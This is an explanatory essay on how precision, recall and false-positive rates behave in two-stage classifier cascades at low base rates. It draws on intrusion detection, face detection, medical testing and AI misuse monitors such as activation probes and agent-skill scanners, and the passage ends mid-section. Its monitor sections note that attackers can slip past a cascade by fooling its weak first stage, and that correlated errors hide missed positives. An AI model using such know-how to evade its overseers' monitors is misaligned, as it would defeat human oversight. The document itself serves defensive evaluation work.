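# Evaluating classifier cascades when positives are rare: precision and false-positive rate at low base rates

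## Detectors, base rates and two-stage screening

A detector is a program that searches a set of items for a particular kind, such as forged payments, infected files or requests for help with making a weapon. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those that score above a threshold. Depending on the system, a flag may block a reply, hold back a software package or send a case to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more of the bad items but also flags more of the innocent ones.

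A positive is an item of the kind the detector is meant to find, such as a harmful or malicious one. Every other item is a negative. These labels describe the item itself, regardless of its score. The detector can flag or not flag either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
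| Negative | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Five rates follow from the counts in this table:

- Base rate, or prevalence: the share of positives among all items, (TP + FN) / all.
- Recall, or true-positive rate: the share of positives that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- False-positive rate (FPR): the share of negatives that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision: the share of flagged items that are positives, TP / (TP + FP).
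- Flag rate: the share of all items that the detector flags, (TP + FP) / all.

Recall and FPR each use counts from a single row of the table, while precision uses counts from a column, which combines different rows. Precision therefore depends as much on the number of items in each row as on the quality of the detector.

### From recall to precision

Suppose N items pass through a detector. The positives number N × base rate, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The negatives number N × (1 − base rate), and the detector flags a share of those equal to its FPR. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, and N cancels:

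$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{FPR}}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability that a harmful item is flagged to the probability that a flagged item is harmful, the one a reviewer needs to know.

Suppose a chatbot monitor with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% screens 1,000,000 exchanges, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply. Ten of the exchanges are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless exchanges, or about 1,000. A reviewer who opens all 1,009 alarms finds 9 real cases, so precision is about 0.9%.

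| Base rate | Harmful exchanges per 1,000,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

A team that tested this monitor on equal numbers of positives and negatives would find about one false alarm in every 900 flags. It could then, in good faith, deploy the monitor on traffic where positives are so rare that more than 99% of flags are false.

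When positives are rare, precision reaches one half if the FPR is about equal to the base rate times the recall. With one positive in 100,000 and a recall of 90%, that means an FPR of nine in a million. The monitor above has an FPR about 110 times higher.

Base rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, forecasts how often the model would produce disallowed content in ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, regenerated the last reply with the new one and had an automatic grader label the results. It expected about 8.6 conversation turns in every 100,000 to break its harassment policy. At that base rate, about 7% of the example monitor's flags would be correct. But the forecast also depends on a detector. A grader with an FPR of 0.0086% would produce the same figure even if every turn were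 harmless, and OpenAI warns that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviors.

The formula is elementary, but people seldom get to check it on real data, because they seldom know which of a detector's flags are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could. Their detector scanned the prices of US stock-index futures for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement, and official records showed which announcements had really taken place. They ran it on three sets of dates:

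- On the Federal Reserve's own meeting dates every candidate was a real announcement, so the base rate was 100% and precision was 100%.
- On the first Friday of each month, when US jobs figures usually come out, the base rate was 82% and precision was 91%.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, the window for inflation figures, the base rate was 10.5% and precision was 18%.

The formula predicted 17.7% on the third set, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%. The detector was very poor, with an FPR of 36%, but the first set of dates could not have shown this because it contained no negatives.

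### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

People who judge by intuition how likely a positive result is to be correct tend to ignore the base rate. Huang and colleagues credit Bar-Hillel (1980) with naming this mistake the base-rate fallacy. In the standard medical example, a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Stefan Axelsson (1999) retold this example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and applied the argument to computer security.

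Intrusion detection software reads a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each appearing in about ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If recall drops to a more believable 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall.

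The ability to avoid false alarms limits an intrusion detection system far more than the ability to recognize attacks does. Axelsson put the required false-positive rate at about 1 in 100,000 per event and called it "perhaps unattainably low".

The calculation points to a practical problem only with an assumption about how people respond to false alarms. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson's site would produce 100 false alarms a day (counting ten log records as one event). One officer could in principle read them all, but Axelsson believed that the officer would stop caring about them. No experiments in computer security supported this at the time. The evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its signals are false. This assumption seems the weakest part of the argument,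 and it matters most where a person reads the alarms. If a monitor blocks replies automatically, nobody grows tired of its alarms, and its operator may worry more about how many innocent users it blocks.

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any type of detector could meet the requirement at a useful recall. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the requirement with published test results. Several systems had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high, but the best of the systems that matched known attack patterns came close to the target. Axelsson was wary of the good results because in the largest evaluation, which Lincoln Labs ran for the US defense research agency DARPA, the attacks changed between the training and test data but the background traffic apparently did not. A detector tuned to that traffic would raise few false alarms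 in the test and perhaps many more elsewhere.

Axelsson acknowledges that the figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption. The figure of ten records per intrusion had a firmer basis, an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave in system logs, but Axelsson acknowledges that treating every ten records as one event leaves open how much data a detector should judge at a time. The choice of unit is still a problem, because a monitor that scores single messages and one that scores whole conversations have different base rates and FPRs on the same traffic. A rate of 0.1% therefore means little unless the unit is stated.

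### Screening in two stages

Accurate detectors tend to be expensive. The best ones for text are often language models themselves, and running a second model over everything a first one writes adds up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) speaks of "significant compute cost" in connection with monitoring all of that model's tool use for misaligned behavior. A cascade is a way to cut the bill:

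1. A cheap first stage, also called a prefilter, scores every item.
2. Items below the first stage's threshold pass, and the cascade does not examine them again. Items above it go on to the final classifier. Their share of all items is the escalation rate.
3. The final classifier, which is slower and more accurate, scores the escalated items and flags some of them. Only these flags have consequences.

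The average cost per item is the cost of the first stage plus the escalation rate times the cost of the final classifier. If the first stage costs almost nothing and escalates 5% of items, the cascade costs about a twentieth as much as running the final classifier on every item.

False alarms at the first stage of a cascade also do little harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares an escalation to passing a request up to a manager, where the user notices nothing unless the manager also objects. The first stage can therefore flag far more than anyone would tolerate from a detector that refuses outright. But a positive that the first stage misses never reaches the final classifier. Operators set the first threshold low because of this asymmetry, although how the errors of the two stages combine depends on more than their separate rates.

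#### Monitors for misuse of language models

Companies that run chatbots screen exchanges for attempts to get help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's version. The paper's first cascade used a separate language model for each stage. The first model needed about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Because the first stage runs on all traffic, it can dominate total compute even when its model is lighter. Here it accounted for about 77% of the total, using 1/3 of a unit per incoming exchange against an average of 1/10 for the second stage.

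Their remedy was an activation probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every step of writing a reply. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many.

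A cascade with a probe as its first stage ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) to the final classifier, and the whole system flagged 500 (0.05%). The only difference from the plain scheme is that the final score is a weighted sum of the classifier's score and the probe's.

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 is similar, but its first stage is a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, whether or not they are harmful. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy, then judges whether a response falls into a blocked category. Most of the conversations that the classifier escalates are bound to be legitimate, since most people who ask about biology are students, researchers or just curious.

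#### Scanners for agent skills

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. An agent skill is an installable package of instructions for an agent. According to the format's website, Agent Skills, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and directions for a task. The folder can also include scripts and other resources. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. Installing a skill gives its author some influence over an agent that may have access to private files, passwords and the internet. Malicious instructions can be written in plain English as easily as in code.

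Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, built a cascade for ClawHub, a public registry of skills. Its first stage matches text patterns, analyzes code structure and checks details such as whether a skill's name imitates a popular one, all without a language model. On a small computer that costs 440 US dollars, it processed 49,592 skills in 31 minutes and escalated 6,871 (13.9%). Language models then examine the escalated skills, first with four separate questions and, if suspicion remains, with a jury of three models. Hou and Yang put the average cost at about 0.6 US cents per skill, compared with roughly 1 cent if a single language model read every skill. The saving is smaller than the escalation rate suggests because they spend about 4 cents on each escalated skill. They set the first threshold just below the lowest score of any of the 55 malicious skills in their labeled set, so its reliability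 depends on how well those 55 represent other malicious skills.

*Context Matters* (2026), a survey of the skill ecosystem, reports that three scanners flag about 17%, 36% and 42% of skills on ClawHub. A scanner's precision can't exceed the base rate divided by its flag rate, because it can't correctly flag more malicious skills than there are. Hou and Yang cite an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. If that share held for the whole registry, at most 28% of the flags from the scanner with the highest flag rate could be correct. If the true share were 1%, the maximum would be 2.4%.

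Some skill scanners chain their stages the other way round, so "two-stage scanner" can mean either of two systems with opposite weaknesses. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes an experiment in which the static stage blocks any package it flags and passes only the rest to the language model. The model can then catch what the static stage missed, but no later stage can release a harmless package that the static stage blocked. The static stages of the two tools in the experiment wrongly blocked 18.3% and 45.0% of the harmless packages.

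### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Precision can be calculated from recall, FPR and base rate, but those inputs have to be estimated from data. Labeled benchmarks supply recall and FPR for the items their makers collected, at a base rate their makers chose. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately hard test sets do not represent average production traffic. Researchers can measure how many additional positives a system misses because of a lightweight first stage by running the same items with and without that stage in a controlled experiment. Red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the whole system, examines whether a determined person can get past it. Live traffic gives true escalation and flag rates but does not show which flags were right. Finding that out requires labeling a sample, which must include items that no stage flagged so that missed positives can be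 counted. Such audits come closest to measuring precision and recall in actual use, but a low base rate also hampers them most. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 items would contain, on average, a single positive.

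## How the errors of two stages combine

The formula for precision uses one recall and one FPR, but a two-stage cascade has two of each. Multiplying the two recalls gives the cascade's recall, and multiplying the two FPRs gives its FPR, provided that the second stage's rates are measured only on items the first stage passed to it.

### The product rule

Let r₁ be the share of all positives that the first stage escalates, and f₁ the share of all negatives that it escalates. The final classifier receives only those items. Let r₂ be the share of *escalated* positives that it flags, and f₂ the share of *escalated* negatives that it flags. An item sets off an alarm only if it gets through both stages, so

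$$\text{system recall} = r_1 \times r_2 \qquad\qquad \text{system FPR} = f_1 \times f_2$$

This follows from counting, so it holds for any two classifiers, however similar they are. But the result can be wrong if r₂ and f₂ come from testing the final classifier on ordinary traffic. In the cascade, that classifier receives only items that the first stage escalated because they look harmful, and a harmless item that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another.

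Take a million items with a base rate of 0.1%. The first stage has r₁ = 99% and f₁ = 5%, and the final classifier has r₂ = 95% and f₂ = 2%.

| | Positives | Negatives | Share that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Escalated (5.1% of all items) | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged, if f₂ = 2% | 940 | 999 | 48% |
| Flagged, if f₂ = 20% | 940 | 9,990 | 9% |

The last row describes a cascade whose stages tend to misclassify the same items. A team could easily measure a 2% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and expect about half its alarms to be real, but find that fewer than one in ten are.

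The same arithmetic is easier to follow in odds, meaning the number of positives for each negative. A classifier's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its FPR, and a flag multiplies the odds by that number. In a cascade the ratios multiply:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r_1}{f_1} \times \frac{r_2}{f_2}$$

Here the odds start at 1 to 999. The first stage multiplies them by 19.8 and the final classifier by 47.5, about 940 in all, so the final odds are 0.94 to 1, a precision of 48%. If f₂ is 20%, the final classifier multiplies the odds by only 4.75. At one positive in 100,000, a precision of one half requires a combined factor of about 100,000, which is hard for a single classifier to achieve.

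### The Viola–Jones face detector

The best-known cascade was built for a problem of about that difficulty. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a program that finds faces in photographs. It slides a small square window over the picture at many positions and sizes and classifies the contents of each window. Their test set of 130 pictures contained 507 faces and about 75 million windows, a base rate of roughly 1 in 150,000 if each face counts as one window.

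Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, state the product rule for any number of stages and take care to define each stage's rates on the examples "that get through to it". They illustrate it with ten stages, each of which passes 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of everything else:

| Stages passed | Recall | FPR | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 30% | 3.3 |
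| 2 | 98% | 9% | 11 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.24% | 390 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.0006% | 150,000 |

A stage with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 would be far too weak to use as a detector on its own, but ten such stages in sequence bring the odds that a detection is correct to about even at the test set's base rate.

Later stages are harder to build. Windows that survive the early stages look more like faces than typical windows do, so at a given recall a later stage has a higher FPR. Viola and Jones therefore used more comparisons in later stages. Their classifiers compare the brightness of neighboring rectangles (the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks). The first stage makes two such comparisons, which is enough to pass nearly every face and reject about 60% of other windows, while each of the last twenty stages makes 200. They also trained each later stage on the false alarms of the stages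 before it. After every addition they measured the error rates of the whole cascade so far, so they did not have to assume that the stages err independently. In the 2004 journal version, they add that training the last stages may require searching hundreds of millions of negatives to collect 10,000 that pass all the earlier stages.

The finished 32-stage detector found 90.8% of the 507 faces and made 95 false detections, for a precision of about 83%. Its developers credit Rowley, Baluja and Kanade with an earlier face detector in which a fast neural network picked out candidates for a slower one.

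### Limits on recall and false alarms

Some facts about a cascade hold whatever the relation between its stages. Write r\* and f\* for the recall and FPR that the final classifier would have if it ran on all traffic. Assume that its threshold stays the same and that it judges an item the same way whether or not a first stage came before it. Then every item the cascade flags is one that the first stage escalated *and* one that the final classifier would have flagged on its own. The cascade's alarms are a subset of each stage's, so neither its recall nor its FPR can exceed that of either stage:

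$$r_1 r_2 \le \min(r_1, r^*) \qquad\qquad f_1 f_2 \le \min(f_1, f^*)$$

Recall also has a lower limit of r₁ + r\* − 1. The cascade loses a positive only if at least one stage misses it, so its misses cannot outnumber those of the two stages added together. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) takes this result from a book by the statistician Margaret Pepe.

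Suppose the team in the example had tested the final classifier on ordinary traffic and found r\* = 95% and f\* = 2%. The cascade's recall must then be between 94% and 95%. But its FPR could be anywhere from zero to 2%, and its precision anywhere from about 4.5% to 100%. Testing two good stages separately therefore narrows the cascade's recall to a small range but leaves its precision almost unknown.

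Even with a perfect final classifier (r₂ = 100%), system recall can't exceed r₁. In the example, the first stage discards 10 of the 1,000 positives, and neither improving the final classifier nor loosening its threshold can recover them. Viola and Jones observe that loosening the last stage until it accepts everything is equivalent to removing it, and that any further gain in recall has to come from loosening an earlier stage.

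*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) points out that an attacker who can make the weak first model confident that a prompt is safe doesn't need to fool the strong one. The 99% in the example was measured on a particular set of positives, and attackers will look for others.

Such a loss would also be hard to notice. If r₁ fell from 99% to 50%, the cascade would catch 475 positives instead of 940 but still raise 999 false alarms, so precision would drop from 48% to 32%. An operator who looked only at alarms might well conclude that fewer people were misusing the system that month.

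### When a first stage raises precision

Adding a first stage can only remove alarms. Whether precision goes up depends on which ones it removes. With the final classifier alone, a flag multiplies the odds by r\*/f\*. With the cascade, it multiplies them by r₁r₂/f₁f₂. The cascade has the higher precision when the second ratio is larger, which rearranges to

$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r^*} > \frac{f_1 f_2}{f^*}$$

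The left side is the share of the final classifier's true alarms that survive the first stage, and the right side is the share of its false alarms that survive. So the first stage must drop a larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones. The base rate cancels out of this condition, although the precision still depends on it.

On its own, a final classifier with r\* = 95% and f\* = 2% would raise 950 true alarms and 19,980 false ones, for a precision of 4.5%. If the two stages err independently, the first stage removes 95% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones, and precision rises to 48%. If they share errors as in the last row of the first table, the first stage removes only half of the false alarms, and precision is 9%, about twice that of the final classifier alone. In the worst case, every negative item that the final classifier would flag also passes the first stage. The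 cascade then removes no false alarms but loses a few true ones, so precision falls slightly below 4.5%.

A weak classifier can improve a strong one when the two are combined. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed their strongest classifier. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a weak first stage with a low enough threshold screen out many more would-be false positives than would-be true positives. This is their interpretation, but the inequality above expresses the same condition, and any gain in precision at fixed thresholds must satisfy it.

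### Correlated errors

Medicine has good data on how far f₂ can differ from f\* in practice, because doctors often order tests in sequence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,309 patients who each took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did.

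Used as a cascade, the two tests raise an alarm only when both are positive. The second test's FPR is 8.5% across all healthy patients, but 49% among those the first test wrongly flagged. Multiplying the two tests' overall FPRs would therefore underestimate the cascade's FPR by a factor of almost six.

Repeating one test is close to the worst way to build a cascade, and a monitor that gives the same language model two different prompts comes close to doing this. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Agentic Security*. Their subject is penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. One of the tasks is to judge whether an attempt to get round a chatbot's safety rules succeeded. At a base rate of 5%, a crude pattern matcher with 90% recall and a 30% FPR has a precision of 14%. Adding a second judge with 85% recall and a 10% FPR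 raises precision to 57%, provided that its errors are independent of the matcher's. Noumi and colleagues make clear that these figures are illustrative, and they report no measurements of precision or recall for their own system.

To describe what happens without independence, they introduce a mixing parameter ρ, which runs from 0 to 1 and represents how often the second stage behaves like the first instead of judging for itself. They define it in words. A simple formula that fits their conclusion lets the final classifier copy the first stage on a share ρ of escalated items. Since the first stage has already called all of those items positive, copying means flagging:

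$$r_2(\rho) = \rho + (1-\rho)\,r_2 \qquad\qquad f_2(\rho) = \rho + (1-\rho)\,f_2$$

In the running example this gives:

| ρ | r₂ | f₂ | Final classifier's likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 11.8% | 8.1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 21.6% | 4.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 51% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.9% |

At ρ = 1 the final classifier flags everything it receives, so it adds nothing and precision equals the share of positives among escalated items. This result, with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, requires the final classifier to copy the first stage's decisions on positives as well as negatives. *Agentic Security* describes copying only on items that the first stage got wrong, which among escalated items are the negatives. In that case f₂ would rise to 100% while r₂ stayed at 95%, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and the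 final classifier would slightly lower precision.

Most of the loss in precision occurs at small values of ρ. In the example, copying on one item in ten reduces precision by more than two thirds. Under this model, f₂ cannot fall below ρ and r₂ cannot exceed 1, so the final classifier's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the final classifier can multiply the odds that an item is positive by at most 10, even if it makes no errors of its own. A team with a good final classifier and shared errors of this size would gain more from making the two stages different than from improving the second.

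Noumi and colleagues recommend adding a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model can't fake. In the cancer data, however, repeating the same test removed half of the false positives, so they go too far in calling two prompts to the same model one detector with extra latency. Part of that reduction came from chance variation between two samples taken at different times, and a classifier run twice on identical text may have less such variation.

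#### Positives and negatives separately

A single number for correlation hides something, because the two stages can agree about positives and about negatives to different degrees. A veterinary study of sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the formulas for two tests in series with separate terms. In the notation used here they are

$$r_1 r_2 = r_1 r^* + \text{cov}_+ \qquad\qquad f_1 f_2 = f_1 f^* + \text{cov}_-$$

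where cov₊ is the covariance of the two stages' decisions among positives, and cov₋ the covariance among negatives. Covariance is above zero when the stages agree more often than chance would have them do.

The two terms have opposite effects. Agreement between the stages hurts on negatives, because the final classifier then confirms the first stage's false alarms, but helps on positives, because the cascade loses fewer of them when both stages miss the same ones. Fanshawe and colleagues note that a second test usually raises precision under this rule, but the gain is not guaranteed when the correlations are high and differ between the sick and the healthy.

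The ideal second stage would therefore miss the same positives as the first and share none of its false positives. Nobody knows how to build such a stage, but in a cascade with high recall, the effect on recall is much smaller than the effect on FPR. In the example, cov₊ can change system recall by less than one percentage point in either direction, while cov₋ can multiply the FPR by 20. Making the stages different is well worth the possible loss of recall there. That loss can be larger with two mediocre stages. If each catches 70% of positives, independent errors give a system recall of 49%, and the possible range is 40% to 70%.

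It can be hard to build classifiers that make different errors. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) combined three similarly trained face detectors by vote. At 95 false detections, the vote found 93.2% of the faces, compared with 92.9% for the best single detector. They attribute the small gain to correlated errors.

### Three ways to use the first score

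So far the first stage has either discarded or escalated each item. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues name two other ways to use its score.

A first stage with two thresholds can discard items with low scores, escalate those in the middle and flag those with very high scores outright. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes such a cascade, built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe scores each prompt, and a language model decides only the cases where the score falls between the thresholds. Medical statisticians have a similar rule, "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an unclear first result take the second test.

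Write r_h and f_h for the shares of positives and negatives above the upper threshold, and r_m and f_m for the shares between the two. Then

$$\text{system recall} = r_h + r_m r_2 \qquad\qquad \text{system FPR} = f_h + f_m f_2$$

with r₂ and f₂ now measured on the middle band. The first stage still sets a ceiling on recall, since anything below the lower threshold is gone. But the final classifier no longer does. The cascade can catch positives that the final classifier would have cleared, and it can raise false alarms that the final classifier would have stopped. The FPR can't fall below f_h, whatever happens later.

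When positives are rare, that floor can lower precision substantially. Suppose that in the example 300 positives and 500 negatives score above the upper threshold. If the first stage had escalated them, a final classifier with the usual rates would have cleared 15 of the positives and 490 of the negatives. Flagging all 800 outright therefore adds 15 true alarms and 490 false ones. Recall rises from 94% to 95.6%, and precision falls from 48% to 39%. Outright flagging raises precision only if the items the final classifier would have cleared contain a larger share of positives than the cascade's existing alarms do. It also saves little computing, since 800 items are under 2% of those escalated. The design is justified only if the first stage is right about extreme scores where the final classifier is wrong, which can happen if the two use different evidence.

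**A weighted sum.** The first stage can also escalate items as usual, with the system then adding the two stages' scores with suitable weights and comparing the total with a threshold. Anthropic's cascade on Claude traffic works this way. This keeps information that a plain cascade throws away. Suppose two escalated items get the same score from the final classifier, strong enough to multiply the odds by 300. One barely passed the first stage, with a score twice as common among positives as among negatives. The other's first-stage score was 200 times as common among positives. A plain cascade treats them alike, but if the two stages' errors are independent, the first item has a 38% chance of being positive and the second a 98% chance.

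Adding the two stages' scores is correct if each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios. If the stages' errors are also independent, the equally weighted sum ranks escalated items as well as any rule based on these two scores could. Adding correlated scores with equal weights counts the same evidence twice, so the weights have to be estimated from data in which both stages scored the same items.

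Summing the scores cannot recover an item that the first stage discarded, so r₁ is still the upper limit on recall and f₁ the upper limit on FPR. The product rule also still holds if r₂ and f₂ describe the decisions of the combined score on escalated items. The limits r\* and f\* no longer hold, because a high first-stage score can cause the cascade to flag an item that the final classifier alone would not have flagged.

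| | Discard or escalate | Two thresholds | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall cannot exceed r₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| FPR cannot exceed f₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| Rates and likelihood ratios multiply | yes | no, outright flags add a term | yes, with the combined score's rates |
| Recall and FPR cannot exceed the final classifier's own | yes | no | no |
| Final classifier can clear any escalated item | yes | yes, but outright flags bypass it | depends on the weights |

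### What a cascade costs

With c₁ and c₂ for what the first stage and the final classifier cost per item they examine,

$$\text{expected cost per item} = c_1 + \text{escalation rate} \times c_2$$

The escalation rate consists of escalated positives and escalated negatives. With π for the base rate, it is

$$\pi r_1 + (1-\pi) f_1 = f_1 + \pi\,(r_1 - f_1)$$

The second term is at most π, so when positives are rare the escalation rate is practically equal to f₁. In the running example, it is 5.09% at a base rate of 0.1% and 5.001% at a base rate of 0.001%. Making positives a hundred times rarer therefore reduces the cost of running the final classifier by less than 2%.

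Viola and Jones made the same observation about faces, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leave harmful traffic out of their cost formula. Leaving out the positives no longer works once they are common. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modeled COVID screening using a rapid test with 70% recall and a 3% FPR, followed by a laboratory test for those who test positive. Screening 100,000 people takes 3,034 laboratory tests if 0.05% are infected, barely more than the 3,000 needed if nobody is. If 20% are infected, it takes 16,400.

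An operator can therefore estimate f₁ from the escalation rate on live traffic, without labeling anything. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so if no more than one exchange in a thousand was harmful, its false-positive rate on that traffic was between 5.4% and 5.5%. The escalation rate can't be used to estimate r₁, because harmful exchanges are too rare to affect it much.

As positives become rarer, the cascade uses about the same amount of compute per item but much more per positive it catches. The example cascade runs its final classifier about 54 times for each positive it flags at a base rate of 0.1%, and about 5,300 times at 0.001%. Raising recall takes even more compute for each additional positive. Suppose that lowering the first threshold raised r₁ from 99% to 99.5% and f₁ from 5% to 10%. At the original base rate of 0.1%, the final classifier would examine about 50,000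 more items to catch five more positives.

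## Which performance measures change with the base rate

Test sets for rare harms usually contain a far larger share of positives than real traffic does. If nothing else differs between the two, recall and FPR stay the same, but most other common measures combine counts of positives and negatives, so they depend on the test set's base rate.

As Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, points out, recall, FPR and the ratio of positives to negatives together fix the share of items in every cell of the outcome table. Any rate or score computed from those shares is therefore a function of these three numbers, and it changes with the base rate unless the ratio cancels out. It cancels in the likelihood ratio, for example. The chatbot monitor from the first section, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, gives these values:

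| Measure | Base rate 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 90% | 47% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 99.80% | 99.89% | 99.90% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's decisions. Accuracy is the share of items the detector classifies correctly, and here it rises while precision falls sharply. At the lowest base rate, a program that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99.999%, higher than the monitor's.

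Accuracy can also stay the same by coincidence when the base rate changes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example in which the share of positives falls from a half to a quarter and precision falls from 60% to 33%. Accuracy remains 60%, but only because the classifier correctly labels 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives.

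Changing the base rate can reverse which of two detectors has the higher F1. Suppose detector X has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and detector Y has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.05%. On a balanced test set, X has an F1 of 0.94 and Y has 0.75. At one positive in 1,000, X falls to 0.15 and Y to 0.57. Their F1 scores are equal at about one positive for every 54 negatives. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing a base rate that favors their own method.

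### When recall and FPR change too

All of this assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set resemble those in real traffic. The negatives often don't, because many test sets contain hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, 14% of single-prompt hard negatives and 20% of harmless longer conversations about security. None of these is *the* FPR of the classifier. The FPR on any traffic is an average over the kinds of negatives in it:

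$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k (\text{share of negatives that are of kind } k) \times (\text{FPR on kind } k)$$

If 1% of harmless prompts resembled the single-prompt hard negatives and the rest were ordinary, the overall FPR would be about 0.44%. In a test set where half the negatives were hard, it would be 7.2%. The classifier caught 91% of short attack prompts, so at the same base rate of one in 1,000, its precision would be 17% with the first mix of negatives and 1.3% with the second.

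Cunningham, Peng and colleagues took part of their harmless test data from OR-bench, a collection with many harmless prompts that look harmful. They cautioned that false-positive rates on it would be much higher than on typical user interactions.

Recall can change as well. In medicine, this is called the spectrum effect. A test developed on hospital patients who already seem ill usually catches a smaller share of the sick when doctors use it to screen the general population, and it also raises fewer false alarms among the healthy. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* illustrates this with a model in which prevalence falls because the whole population's average on an underlying quantity shifts. In that model, recall and specificity (the share of negatives that pass) vary by 30%, and likelihood ratios vary tenfold. Similarly, a monitor tested on blatant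 attacks and tricky harmless prompts could have a lower recall and a lower FPR on real traffic than in the test.

### Converting a precision to another base rate

If the kinds of items do stay the same, a reader can convert a published precision without knowing the recall or the FPR. Since a flag multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio at both base rates, that ratio cancels out:

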